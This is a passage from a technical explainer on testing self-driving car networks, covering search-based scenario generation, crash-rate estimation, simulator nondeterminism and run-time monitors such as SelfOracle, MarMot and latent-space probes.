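In the *Lao Siji* experiments, Gao and colleagues made the car much safer by passing the network's plan through a layer of hand-written rules, one of which limits speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. With the full layer, the car caused about 15 front collisions in 433 scenes. Without the speed limit, the same network caused 76. When the raw plan went straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun out of control in 32 scenes, because the controller used the steering to follow plans that required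 harder braking than the car could manage. An offline test of the network would give the same score in all three cases.

### The same error in different places

*LaWanle* also directly tests when an error matters. Gao and colleagues started with turns that a planner normally passed, moved the car slightly as it entered the junction, and let the planner continue. The table shows how many turns the planner then failed.

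| Planner | Car rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | Car rotated 4° towards the outside | Car shifted 5 cm sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 3 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 34 |
| The laboratory's own planner | 5 of 27 | 0 of 26 | 1 of 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 0 of 44 | 14 of 44 | 0 of 88 |

Rotating the plan by 4° caused failures in only one direction, and which direction was dangerous depended on the planner. The researchers also tried to rescue 29 failed turns in AlpaSim by rotating each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by only 0.7°. This saved 16 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction saved two. A score based on the size of errors, ignoring their direction, cannot distinguish these cases.

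Whether the car fails also depends on the road. In the Odyssey simulator, four planners passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. On a straight road, a planner usually has time to correct a drift before it matters.

An offline score would count 13 missed images the same way in every cut-in, but the danger they pose depends on the gap and the closing speed. In the original example, the other car is 10 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, and 13 missed images use up all the time the self-driving car has before it must brake. If the other car is 40 m ahead, the self-driving car has 7.3 seconds, or 73 images, before it must brake. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the gap does not shrink.

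Engineers therefore need to find the situations in which a network's ordinary errors become dangerous, but they cannot try them all. The 32 attributes in the steering experiments allow more than 2<sup>32</sup> combinations, and simulating them at half an hour each would take one computer about 245,000 years. So engineers use search algorithms to choose which scenarios to simulate, and some vary the network's errors along with the scenario.

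## How does automated search find scenarios nobody thought of?

Simulating every combination of parameters is slow for a simple cut-in and impossible for a more complex one. The logical cut-in scenario has three parameters, so testing 20 values of each gives 20<sup>3</sup> = 8,000 combinations. In a 2026 experiment described below, one simulated cut-in took about 28 seconds, so 8,000 would take 63 hours on one computer. A more realistic scenario might also vary how quickly the other car changes lane, the positions of two further cars, the rain and the height of the sun. With ten parameters, there are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, combinations, which would take nine million years to simulate on one computer.

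Even with 8,000 simulations, the grid tests gaps only at 2 m intervals from 2 to 40 m, so it would miss a crash that happens only at gaps between 8.5 and 9.5 m. It would also waste thousands of simulations on cars that are far ahead or pulling away. Search-based testing avoids much of this waste by using the results so far to choose what to simulate next.

### The search loop

Engineers first divide the logical scenario into what stays fixed and what may vary. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, call these the static configuration and the search space. If the cut-in always takes place on the same stretch of motorway, a concrete scenario is just a list of numbers from the search space, such as (20, 15, 10). The search then repeats a short loop:

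1. Draw a first set of scenarios, the population, from the search space.
2. Run each one in the simulator with the driving system in control of its car.
3. Score how near each run came to a violation, for instance by the smallest gap between the two cars.
4. Select the scenarios with the worst scores as parents. Combine the parameters of two parents (crossover) and change some values at random (mutation) to produce new scenarios.
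5. Simulate and score the new scenarios, and continue until the time runs out.

The score, or fitness function, is separate from the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. A search needs both because a "pass" doesn't indicate how close the run came to failing. If every scenario in the first population passes, only the score distinguishes a miss by 2 m from a miss by 20 m.

The table follows the cut-in through two generations. All its numbers are invented, based on an imaginary car that takes 0.8 seconds to respond to a cut-in and then brakes as the EU text assumes. The algorithm receives only the smallest gap in each run.

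| Scenario | Self-driving car (m/s) | Other car (m/s) | Starting gap (m) | Origin | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 10 | Random | 2.7 |
| B | 28 | 18 | 36 | Random | 17.2 |
| C | 24 | 22 | 12 | Random | 9.6 |
| D | 16 | 18 | 5 | Random | 5.0 |
| E | 20 | 15 | 5 | Speeds from A, gap from D | Crash |
| F | 16 | 18 | 10 | Speeds from D, gap from A | 10.0 |
| G | 20 | 15 | 9 | A with a shorter gap | 1.7 |
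| H | 16 | 15 | 5 | D with a slower other car | 3.9 |

A and D have the smallest gaps in the first generation, so they become the parents of the second. Scenario E combines A's speeds with D's gap and ends in a crash, although neither parent did. The crash also counts as avoidable under the EU rule for cut-ins, because one second was left before impact. A third generation would come mainly from E and G, and the search would concentrate on short gaps.

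D was harmless because the other car was faster and pulled away, but it still became a parent. With a score based on time to collision, it would have ranked last. The choice of score therefore determines which scenarios the search explores, and with a different score the same loop can be used to find other things, such as errors in a run-time monitor.

### Making each simulation count

High-fidelity simulators are slow because they generate camera images or lidar points and model the car's physics in detail. One remedy is a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts a scenario's score from its parameters. In *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, Ul Haq (2022) compared offline and online tests of steering networks, then built SAMOTA, a testing method that uses surrogate models.

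Suppose a run fails when the time to collision drops below 0.5 seconds, and the surrogate's predictions are wrong by 0.3 seconds on average. If the surrogate predicts 1.4 seconds, the whole range from 1.1 to 1.7 seconds is above the threshold, so the search accepts the prediction. If it predicts 0.6 seconds, the range from 0.3 to 0.9 seconds includes both failing and safe values, so the search runs the simulator.

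A surrogate is difficult to build because it has to imitate the entire closed loop of network, vehicle and traffic. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) try to predict only whether a simple simulator would give the same pass-or-fail result as a detailed one that takes more computing. The simple simulator gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles and uses a simplified model of the car's motion. They run a set of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier on the results. During the search, they run a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier is more than 80% confident that the two results would match, and otherwise in the detailed one.

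One of their test cases was a cut-in with four parameters: the self-driving car's speed, the difference in speed, the distance at which the lane change starts and its duration. The driving system was Autoware Mini, which also drives a research car at the University of Tartu, and the high-fidelity simulator was CARLA. The researchers repeated the 2.5-hour search six times for each method and counted only failures that also occurred in the high-fidelity simulator. They did the same for a pedestrian crossing the road, with three-hour searches, and for a motorway lane change by another driving system, FrenetiX, with six-hour searches. The table gives averages per search.

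| Search method | Cut-ins tried | Cut-in failures | Pedestrian failures | Lane-change failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 613 | 0 | 17 | 6 |
| High-fidelity simulator only | 320 | 129 | 76 | 16 |
| Surrogate model | 825 | 88 | 164 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 305 | 177 | 247 | 44 |

In the cut-in case, the search using the surrogate tried far more scenarios than the plain high-fidelity search but found fewer failures. The surrogate helped in the other two cases. SimFusion found the most failures in all three. Speed cannot explain its lead in the cut-in case, because it tried slightly fewer scenarios than the high-fidelity search, but 58% of its scenarios failed, compared with 40% for the high-fidelity search.

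Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for the gain, but their own control experiment suggests that it explains only part of it. On the lane change, SimFusion did 22% better than a version that chose between the two simulators at random. That means the random version would have found about 36 failures, still more than twice as many as the high-fidelity simulator alone.

The comparison also leaves out training time. Collecting the paired runs took 7.4 hours for Autoware, which the researchers spread over six searches. A team that needed only one pedestrian search could instead spend that time on more high-fidelity simulation. If it kept finding failures at the same rate, it would find about 264, slightly more than SimFusion's 247.

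### Several safety requirements

A self-driving car has to satisfy many largely unrelated requirements. In the cut-in, it must avoid hitting the car ahead and stay in its lane. If engineers average the scores for these requirements, they can miss the most useful scenarios. Suppose 0 means a violation and 1 means complete safety. A scenario that scores 0.1 for collision and 0.9 for lane-keeping averages 0.5, while one that scores 0.4 for both averages 0.4. A search for the lowest average would therefore pick the second scenario, although the first is much closer to a crash.

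Many-objective search scores each requirement separately and saves the scenarios that come closest to violating each one. Ul Haq points out that a good driving system may never violate some requirements, so the algorithm has to detect when it is making no progress on one and use its remaining time on the others. He also notes that weather and lighting often stay the same throughout a simulated run. His method, MORLOT, uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards, to change the surroundings while the car is driving.

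### Finding different crashes

A search that favours near-crashes tends to return to the first kind of crash it finds, so hundreds of crashes may all come from one fault. It builds each generation of scenarios from earlier ones that came close to crashing in much the same way, and the new scenarios resemble them. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted 100 consecutive steps of an established search tool, AV-Fuzzer, and saw that most of its crashes were of one type.

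Some searches counter this with a novelty score, which rewards distance from the scenarios already found. Chen and colleagues instead split the search into two stages. They represent each of the other vehicles by a speed and a manoeuvre (go straight, move left or move right) for every second. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. If another car cuts in and the self-driving car reaches the same point 2 seconds later, that is a conflict, even though nothing dangerous has happened.

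The first stage looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. When two vehicles reach the same place 3 to 15 seconds apart, the algorithm makes the other vehicle drive 1 m/s faster or slower up to that point to bring the arrivals closer together. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into crashes, for instance by making a vehicle ahead brake. For N conflicts with time differences Δt<sub>i</sub>, it uses the score

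(1/N) Σ (3 − Δt<sub>i</sub>) + (3 − Δt<sub>min</sub>)

so two conflicts of 1 and 2 seconds give 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The first term rewards closeness in every conflict, and the second gives extra weight to the closest.

The researchers tested Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, on a simulated straight road with two other vehicles, using the LGSVL simulator. They ran each search method three times, with 1,600 simulations per run, and classified the crashes caused by Apollo according to the vehicles' paths and manoeuvres. MOSAT, the third method in the table, changes several actions at once to create complete manoeuvres.

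| Search method | Crashes | Types of crash | Simulations to first crash | Simulations to find all its types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 | 1,045 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 | 802 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 | 699 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many crashes as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types. Without its first stage, the search for conflicts, the two-stage search found only seven types, so that stage does seem to provide the variety. The two-stage search's lead over MOSAT is less certain, because its three runs found 9, 11 and 12 types, and the worst run only equalled MOSAT's average.

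Measures of variety can also overlook whole kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped their cut-in failures by features such as speed and smallest gap. SimFusion's failures covered every group, while the surrogate's covered 17% of them. But the groups come from the failures that the competing methods found, so a kind of failure that all of them missed would not lower any method's coverage.

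### Estimating how often the car would crash

SimFusion's cut-ins led to failures 58% of the time because the algorithm searched for failures. Ordinary cut-ins are mostly harmless, so this figure is not a crash rate. To estimate a crash rate, engineers can use importance sampling, sometimes called accelerated testing. They simulate dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and then correct the estimate for the difference.

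Let p(x) be the frequency of scenario x on the road and q(x) its frequency in the test. If f(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate after n simulations is

(1/n) Σ f(x<sub>i</sub>) · p(x<sub>i</sub>)/q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap under 5 m, and that the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. Random simulation would need about 10 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. A tester who makes half the simulated gaps shorter than 5 m needs only 2,000 runs. About 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or one crash per 100,000 cut-ins.

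The method depends on knowing p(x). If gaps under 5 m are twice as common as p(x) implies, the estimate is half what it should be. The method also depends on oversampling the right region. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 100,000 cut-ins with longer gaps, perhaps because spray hides the other car. This doubles the true rate, but the 1,000 simulations with longer gaps have a 99% chance of missing these crashes, and the estimate would then look precise despite being half the true rate.

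Sampling can also take a lot of compute. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), the usual methods for sampling rare failures rely on a simulator that takes little compute to run. SimFusion's results show how much such a simulator can miss.

### Scenarios from language models and world models

Language models can help a search start from more interesting scenarios than random ones. The tool Legend uses one to turn accident reports into logical scenarios, then searches these for crashes. Chen and colleagues compared Legend with their own two-stage search, which started from random traffic, on a full map of San Francisco. In 1,600 simulations, Legend found 110 crashes of 11 types, and the two-stage search found 178 crashes of 13 types. Legend found its first crash sooner, after 11 simulations instead of 20. In this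 comparison, the language model gave no advantage in variety over a well-designed search, but the researchers do not claim that their method is superior, since better accident reports might improve Legend.

*TrafficAlign* (2026) trains a language model on scenarios from real driving videos to generate test scenarios. In tests of three driving models, its scenarios produced a collision rate up to 10.8% higher than those from an earlier tool, ChatScene. Further training on the scenarios reduced the driving models' average collision rate by up to 36.1%. This reduction is the more useful result, because a tool can raise the collision rate in tests simply by generating crashes that no car could avoid.

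World models also generate the sensor data. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This could extend testing to things that no ordinary simulator contains. But a car that brakes for a generated elephant, even a convincing one, may not brake for a real one. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that scenarios can look realistic and still be unsuitable for testing, for example because no real vehicle could follow the generated path.

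### Crashes that no car could avoid

If the search score rewards any crash, even one the self-driving car could not have avoided, the easiest solution is to have another car cut in 2 m ahead and brake hard, and such crashes can fill the results.

Engineers can filter the results or restrict the search. The EU rule could serve as a filter. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, it would discard crashes that start from a gap of less than about 4 m. Chen and colleagues record only crashes that their rules attribute to Apollo, and they don't alter a vehicle behind it in the same lane to cause a rear-end crash. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary to control the other traffic while checking that its behaviour remains valid, and then searches over the starting conditions. In tests on two driving systems in a simple motorway simulator, this approach found over 22% more failure patterns than the methods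 it was compared with.

Not all tests use such filters. In the SimFusion cut-in, a run failed whenever the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds. This rule counts near misses as failures, whether or not a better driver could have kept a larger margin. The 177 failures per search are therefore good evidence about the search method, but they do not amount to 177 faults in Autoware Mini.

### When the same test gives different results

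The search loop relies on a scenario getting the same score each time it runs. If the same cut-in ends with a 2.7 m gap in one run and a crash in the next, the algorithm may choose parent scenarios largely by luck.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran all 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times each in CARLA with the same driving system. The number of violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios (44%). Violations included driving too slowly, so not all of these scenarios alternated between safe and dangerous. But collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results.

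One of the least stable scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which produced six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated past the self-driving car before cutting in, and a severe collision ended the test. In another, the other car was still behind when it cut in. The collision was gentler, and the self-driving car completed its route.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, had already found that vehicles in CARLA followed different paths under identical starting conditions, and they attributed this partly to CARLA's game engine. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and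 failed on others, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one CARLA run the car left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building, while another run of the same test was uneventful.

Better simulators can reduce the variation. When Osikowicz and colleagues used MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, with a different driving system, the outcome changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. They traced most of the variation in CARLA to how it sets up scenarios, which its developers may be able to correct.

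Otherwise engineers have to repeat their tests. If a scenario ends in a crash half the time, a single run has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the crash, while ten runs have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing it. But running every cut-in ten times would reduce the number of scenarios covered in a 2.5-hour search from 320 to 32. Engineers can save time by repeating only the tests that look unstable. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unstable tests from a single run, and the classifiers worked well in the three combinations the researchers tried.

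A crash that occurs in three runs out of ten still deserves attention, because real traffic varies too. Engineers must separate such crashes from simulator errors, such as the known collision-detection fault that Osikowicz and colleagues mention in the version of CARLA they used.

### From the simulator to the road

Different simulators can also produce different results for the same scenario. The two simulators in each SimFusion experiment gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were safe runs, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

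*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and placing more trust in the verdicts when the two agree. This may remove failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. If one simulator is simple and the other detailed, however, the rule would discard most of the failures, including those that arise because the detailed simulator models perception. Two simulators can also share an error, so their results still need to be compared with driving on the road.

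Engineers can repeat the worst scenarios on a test track, and if a simulated crash turns out to be false, they have only lost some track time. A scenario that passes in simulation but would fail on the road is a more serious error, because nobody has a reason to test it on the track. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* argues that simulation cannot replace driverless driving. A company with such a large fleet has an interest in saying this, but the disagreement between simulators supports it.

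### When a search finds nothing

In the SimFusion experiment, six searches with the low-fidelity simulator ran a total of 3,675 cut-ins and found no confirmed failure. Searches over the same parameter ranges with the high-fidelity simulator found an average of 129 failures each. Engineers who had only the low-fidelity simulator might have concluded that Autoware Mini handled cut-ins well.

A search can also stop making progress long before it runs out of failures. AV-Fuzzer found five types of crash in about 700 simulations and no new ones in the remaining 900. On the same road, one run of the two-stage search found three new types in quick succession at around 1,200 simulations.

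A search that finds no failures also does not give a statistical bound on the failure rate. The 3/n rule for failure-free miles works for tests drawn at random from normal driving, which is not how a search chooses its scenarios. Even 8,000 random cut-ins without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below one in 2,700 cut-ins.

A search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety if the engineers know that the method can find faults. They could plant one, for example by delaying the network's response to vehicles on the left, and check that the search discovers it. They could also examine the scenarios the search skipped. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in a simulator that needs little compute and reran them in one that needs more. In the second simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane changes failed.

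### In what sense the scenarios are unexpected

People choose the parameters and their ranges before the search begins, so it can only find scenarios within those ranges. In the example with invented numbers, scenario E is an ordinary situation, and it is unexpected only because nobody had predicted that this car would crash at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 m. Unexpected responses like this are often what engineers most need to know about.

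More detailed descriptions of traffic can produce events that nobody specified. In one of the crashes that Chen and colleagues found, a waiting car started to merge into Apollo's lane, then moved back when a stopped vehicle began to move. Apollo failed to slow down in time and hit it. The abandoned merge resulted from the speeds and lane changes that the algorithm had assigned to each vehicle, second by second.

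But no sequence of speeds and lane changes can add a pedestrian, a patch of ice or a lorry carrying a boat. Somebody has to put these into the search space or use a model that can generate them. Language models and world models make the space much larger, and they may supply objects that the engineers would not have listed. They depend on their training data and prompts, so the search still leaves out some of what the car will meet on the road.

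## What can a monitor tell about the network while the car is driving?

When a car on the road meets a situation that no search covered, a run-time monitor has to use indirect signals to determine whether the network is likely to fail. Some of these signals, such as a disagreement between camera and radar, would work for any perception software. Others are specific to trained networks and use the training data, the network's inner layers or how its output changes when the image changes slightly.

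### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

A network that sorts images into classes already produces something that looks like a confidence. Its last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores x<sub>i</sub> into positive numbers that add up to 1:

σ<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>x<sub>j</sub></sup>

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these numbers is low, but it can fail badly. In their tutorial on run-time monitoring, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with at least 95% confidence.

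One cause is the exponential, which exaggerates differences between scores. With two classes and raw scores of 6 and 2, softmax gives the first class 98%. Dividing the scores by 3 first lowers that to 79%. This correction, called temperature scaling, let Cheng and colleagues filter out many of the clothing pictures while accepting the digits. But in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) ranked a classifier's answers on ordinary images by confidence and found errors even among the most confident. A network that outputs a steering angle also usually has no softmax step.

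### Unfamiliar images

SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), ignores the driving network and looks only at the camera image. It uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same images as the driving network, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x′ over all N pixel values:

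u = (1/N) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)²

Engineers set the alarm threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator, to which they added nightfall, rain and snow. Their data included 765 labelled episodes of cars crashing or leaving the road. SelfOracle clearly outperformed DeepRoad, an earlier method of checking input images, at a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

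According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that its only connection to the driving network is their shared training images. SelfOracle would give the same camera image the same score whether engineers had trained the driving network well or badly on those images.

### Patterns inside the network

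Other monitors read the values of the network's units. Suppose a monitor watches three units, whose values for one image are 0.4, −1.2 and 2.0. Writing 1 for a positive value and 0 otherwise gives the pattern 101. Engineers record the patterns from all the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern not on the list. Because many harmless images also produce new patterns, engineers may allow a pattern to differ from a recorded one in a few places.

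Engineers can record the smallest and largest value of each unit during training, then flag any value outside those ranges while the car is driving. This monitor misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range. For example, if two units always rise and fall together in training, a high value of one with a low value of the other is unusual, but the two values can each be within range. Engineers can reduce the problem by grouping the training images and recording separate ranges for each group.

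*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* tested this kind of monitor on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in daylight caused false alarms. To reduce these, the paper calculated, for every training image, all the values the units could take if the input or an inner layer changed slightly, and added the resulting patterns to the list. This cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

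The method provably raises an alarm only when no training image lies within the chosen distance of the current one, but an alarm doesn't prove that the network's output is wrong.

ThirdEye (Stocco et al., 2022) uses attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. If a network that normally responds to lane markings begins to respond to shadows, the map changes even when the steering angle still looks reasonable. ThirdEye turns each map into a single score, for instance by averaging its pixels or measuring how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. According to *MarMot*, producing the maps takes several runs of the driving network per image, which may be too much for a small on-board computer.

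### Disagreement and inconsistency

Engineers can also measure uncertainty by asking for several answers to the same image. An ensemble consists of, say, ten driving networks that engineers trained from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on images like those in the training set and to differ elsewhere, so the monitor uses the standard deviation of their M outputs O<sub>i</sub> around the mean Ō as its score:

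u = √[(1/M) Σ (O<sub>i</sub> − Ō)²]

Dropout sampling needs only one network. The monitor runs it many times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and again calculates the standard deviation of the outputs. Neither method detects a mistake that all the outputs share. If the training data contained no vehicles of a certain shape, all ten networks may classify the lane as empty with high confidence.

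MarMot checks whether the network responds consistently to harmless changes to the image. It slightly darkens the image, blurs it or adds a little noise, none of which should affect the steering. It can also mirror the image from left to right, which should reverse the steering angle. If the network steers by s on the original and s′ on the mirrored image, the score is |−s − s′|. A network that steers 3° right on the original and 2° left on the mirrored image scores 1°.

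The changed image must still be one that the network ought to handle. Mirroring suits a lane-following car with a central camera, but a mirrored motorway shows traffic driving on the wrong side. When another car cuts in, darkening the image would be a safer test, because a car 10 m ahead requires the same braking in slightly dimmer light.

### From normal driving to an alarm

Suppose engineers want to use the mirror test on a car that processes ten images a second. This example follows MarMot's steps, but the angles are invented.

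The engineers first train the driving network as usual. The monitor needs no training of its own, only recordings of normal driving. They run the mirror test on every image in these recordings and find that the two answers typically disagree by 1°. Because a single odd image shouldn't cause an alarm, they smooth the scores by combining the last ten:

smoothed score = u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>/2 + u<sub>3</sub>/3 + … + u<sub>10</sub>/10

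Here u<sub>1</sub> comes from the latest image in the sum and u<sub>10</sub> from the oldest. A steady disagreement of 1° gives a sum of 2.93. The highest smoothed score in the normal recordings is 4.1, and the engineers add a 10% margin, so the threshold is 4.51.

Now the car drives into fog, and the disagreement rises from 1° to 2°. The smoothed score is 3.93 after one foggy image, 4.43 after two and 4.76 after three, which triggers the alarm. If a single image had a disagreement of 2.5° and the images around it were normal, the score would rise only to 4.43. In this example the smoothing prevents a false alarm, but the monitor needs three images, or 0.3 seconds, to raise the alarm in fog. In the original cut-in, the self-driving car has 1.3 seconds before it must brake.

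### Early results on a rover and in a simulator

MarMot's 2023 experiments compared these methods on two lane-following systems: a small physical rover on two indoor circuits marked with coloured tape, and NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network in the Udacity simulator. The tests on both systems used images disturbed by, for example, fog or noise, and networks deliberately trained badly, for instance with wrong steering labels. A failure counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm before the vehicle left the road.

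Where the table gives two figures, they are for the rover's two circuits. A stretch of normal driving counts as one false alarm if the monitor raises any alarms during it. For the rover, a stretch was one lap.

| Monitor | Rover: disturbed images detected | Rover: faulty networks detected | Rover: false alarms | Simulator: bad weather and darkness detected | Simulator: faulty networks detected | Simulator: false alarms |
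|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35%, 65% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 10% | 54% | 43% | 20% |
| MarMot, increased contrast | 6%, 4% | 77%, 77% | 0%, 0% | 17% | 88% | 20% |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 9%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 31%, 37% | 53%, 33% | 7%, 3% | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Dropout sampling | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% | 0%, 0% | 17% | 46% | 20% |

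No monitor was best in every test. SelfOracle detected every weather failure in the simulator but no faulty networks on the rover. The mirror test caught all the faulty networks on the rover but fewer than half of those in the simulator. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that a monitor with good published results will work on a different car.

The threshold explains part of the difference. Dropout sampling detected none of the disturbed images on the rover's second circuit, but its scores still contained some information, with an AUROC of 0.735. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lower threshold would have caught some of these failures but also caused more false alarms.

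Warning time also varied. With disturbed images, the rover left the track after about five to seven seconds on average. Every monitor did much worse when only alarms raised at least one or two seconds before the departure counted. With a faulty network, the rover stayed on the track for 20 to 40 seconds, and MarMot detected faulty networks almost as well even when the alarm had to come four seconds before the rover left the track. A cut-in is more like the sudden image disturbances, and it allows even less time.

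Some methods were also too slow to keep up with the rover's camera, which recorded an image every 0.1 seconds. Dropout sampling took 0.175 seconds per image because it ran the network 16 times, and the ensemble took slightly more than 0.1 seconds. The fastest autoencoder took 0.011 seconds. These times come from a small computer without a graphics processor, so a full-size car could probably run all of the methods, though its driving network would also be larger.

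### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Several of these monitors measure how far the current situation is from the training data. Engineers call inputs that differ from that data "out of distribution". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of these inputs are harmless and that some familiar inputs are unsafe. It recommends judging a monitor by whether it detects the network's wrong predictions.

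Networks can also make dangerous mistakes on images like those they were trained on. Ferreira and colleagues note that the best object detector on a standard test set scored about 63%, although its test images came from the same source as its training images. A grey car cutting in on a dry motorway at noon resembles thousands of training images. If the network misses the car, the autoencoder may still reconstruct the image perfectly and raise no alarm.

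An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily dangerous. A new advertisement on a bridge may produce a large reconstruction error while the car follows an empty lane safely. In the rover experiments, some disturbances and faults were mild enough for the rover to complete its laps. On the first circuit, the mirror test still raised an alarm in 50% of the laps with mild image disturbances and in 53% of the laps with slightly faulty networks. The ensemble raised no alarms in the laps with mild image disturbances, but it raised an alarm in 43% of the laps with slightly faulty networks.

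The kind of unfamiliarity matters as well. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs. That network can't give the right answer, however clear the image. In fog, the network has the right categories but lacks a clear view, so another sensor may help. An overturned lorry belongs to a known category but looks unlike the lorries in the training data, so cleaning up the image will not help.

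### Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

Recent monitors often learn from examples of failure. Engineers label recorded moments when a driving network performed badly, then train a small second network, called a probe, to recognise such moments from the driving network's internal values. RiskMonitor (2025) predicts collisions this way for the end-to-end planners VAD and UniAD.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) used recordings of real driving from the nuScenes dataset to test whether VAD's internal values add anything to what engineers can observe from outside. The internal probe used 512 numbers from VAD's planning layers. A second network used 24 numbers describing the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the six points of VAD's planned path over the next three seconds. Both were small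 networks of the same type, and the researchers fixed all their settings before looking at the test recordings.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting several kinds of failure.

| Failure in VAD's plan | Internal values only | Observable inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human driver's path, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| More than 1 m to one side of that path after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 |
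| Touches the road edge where the human driver did not | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 |

The observable data did better in three of the four cases and equally well in the other. Advani and colleagues found that combining both kinds of data was not clearly better than using the observable data alone. Their output-based monitor also did better on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images, scoring 0.825 compared with 0.780 for the internal probe.

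One objection to the 0.924 is that it's circular, because the monitor could see the planned path and the researchers defined failure by comparing that same path with the human driver's. The last two rows avoid most of this circularity because they depend on the positions of road edges and other road users, which the 24 numbers don't contain. Looking inside the network still gave no advantage in those rows, but both monitors were much less accurate.

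The figures may also overstate how well the monitors work, because they mix easy and difficult driving. VAD's planned direction differs from the human's far more often in turns than on straight roads. A monitor that received only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795 for this kind of error, because the command shows when the car is turning. On sharply curved paths, where such errors were most common, every monitor did little better than chance.

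The novelty results in Advani and colleagues' audit support Ferreira and colleagues' warning. The audit measured how unusual VAD's internal image values were compared with those from training. These scores predicted bad plans and collisions about as well as a coin toss, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. For LaneSegNet, novelty scores were somewhat informative, with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

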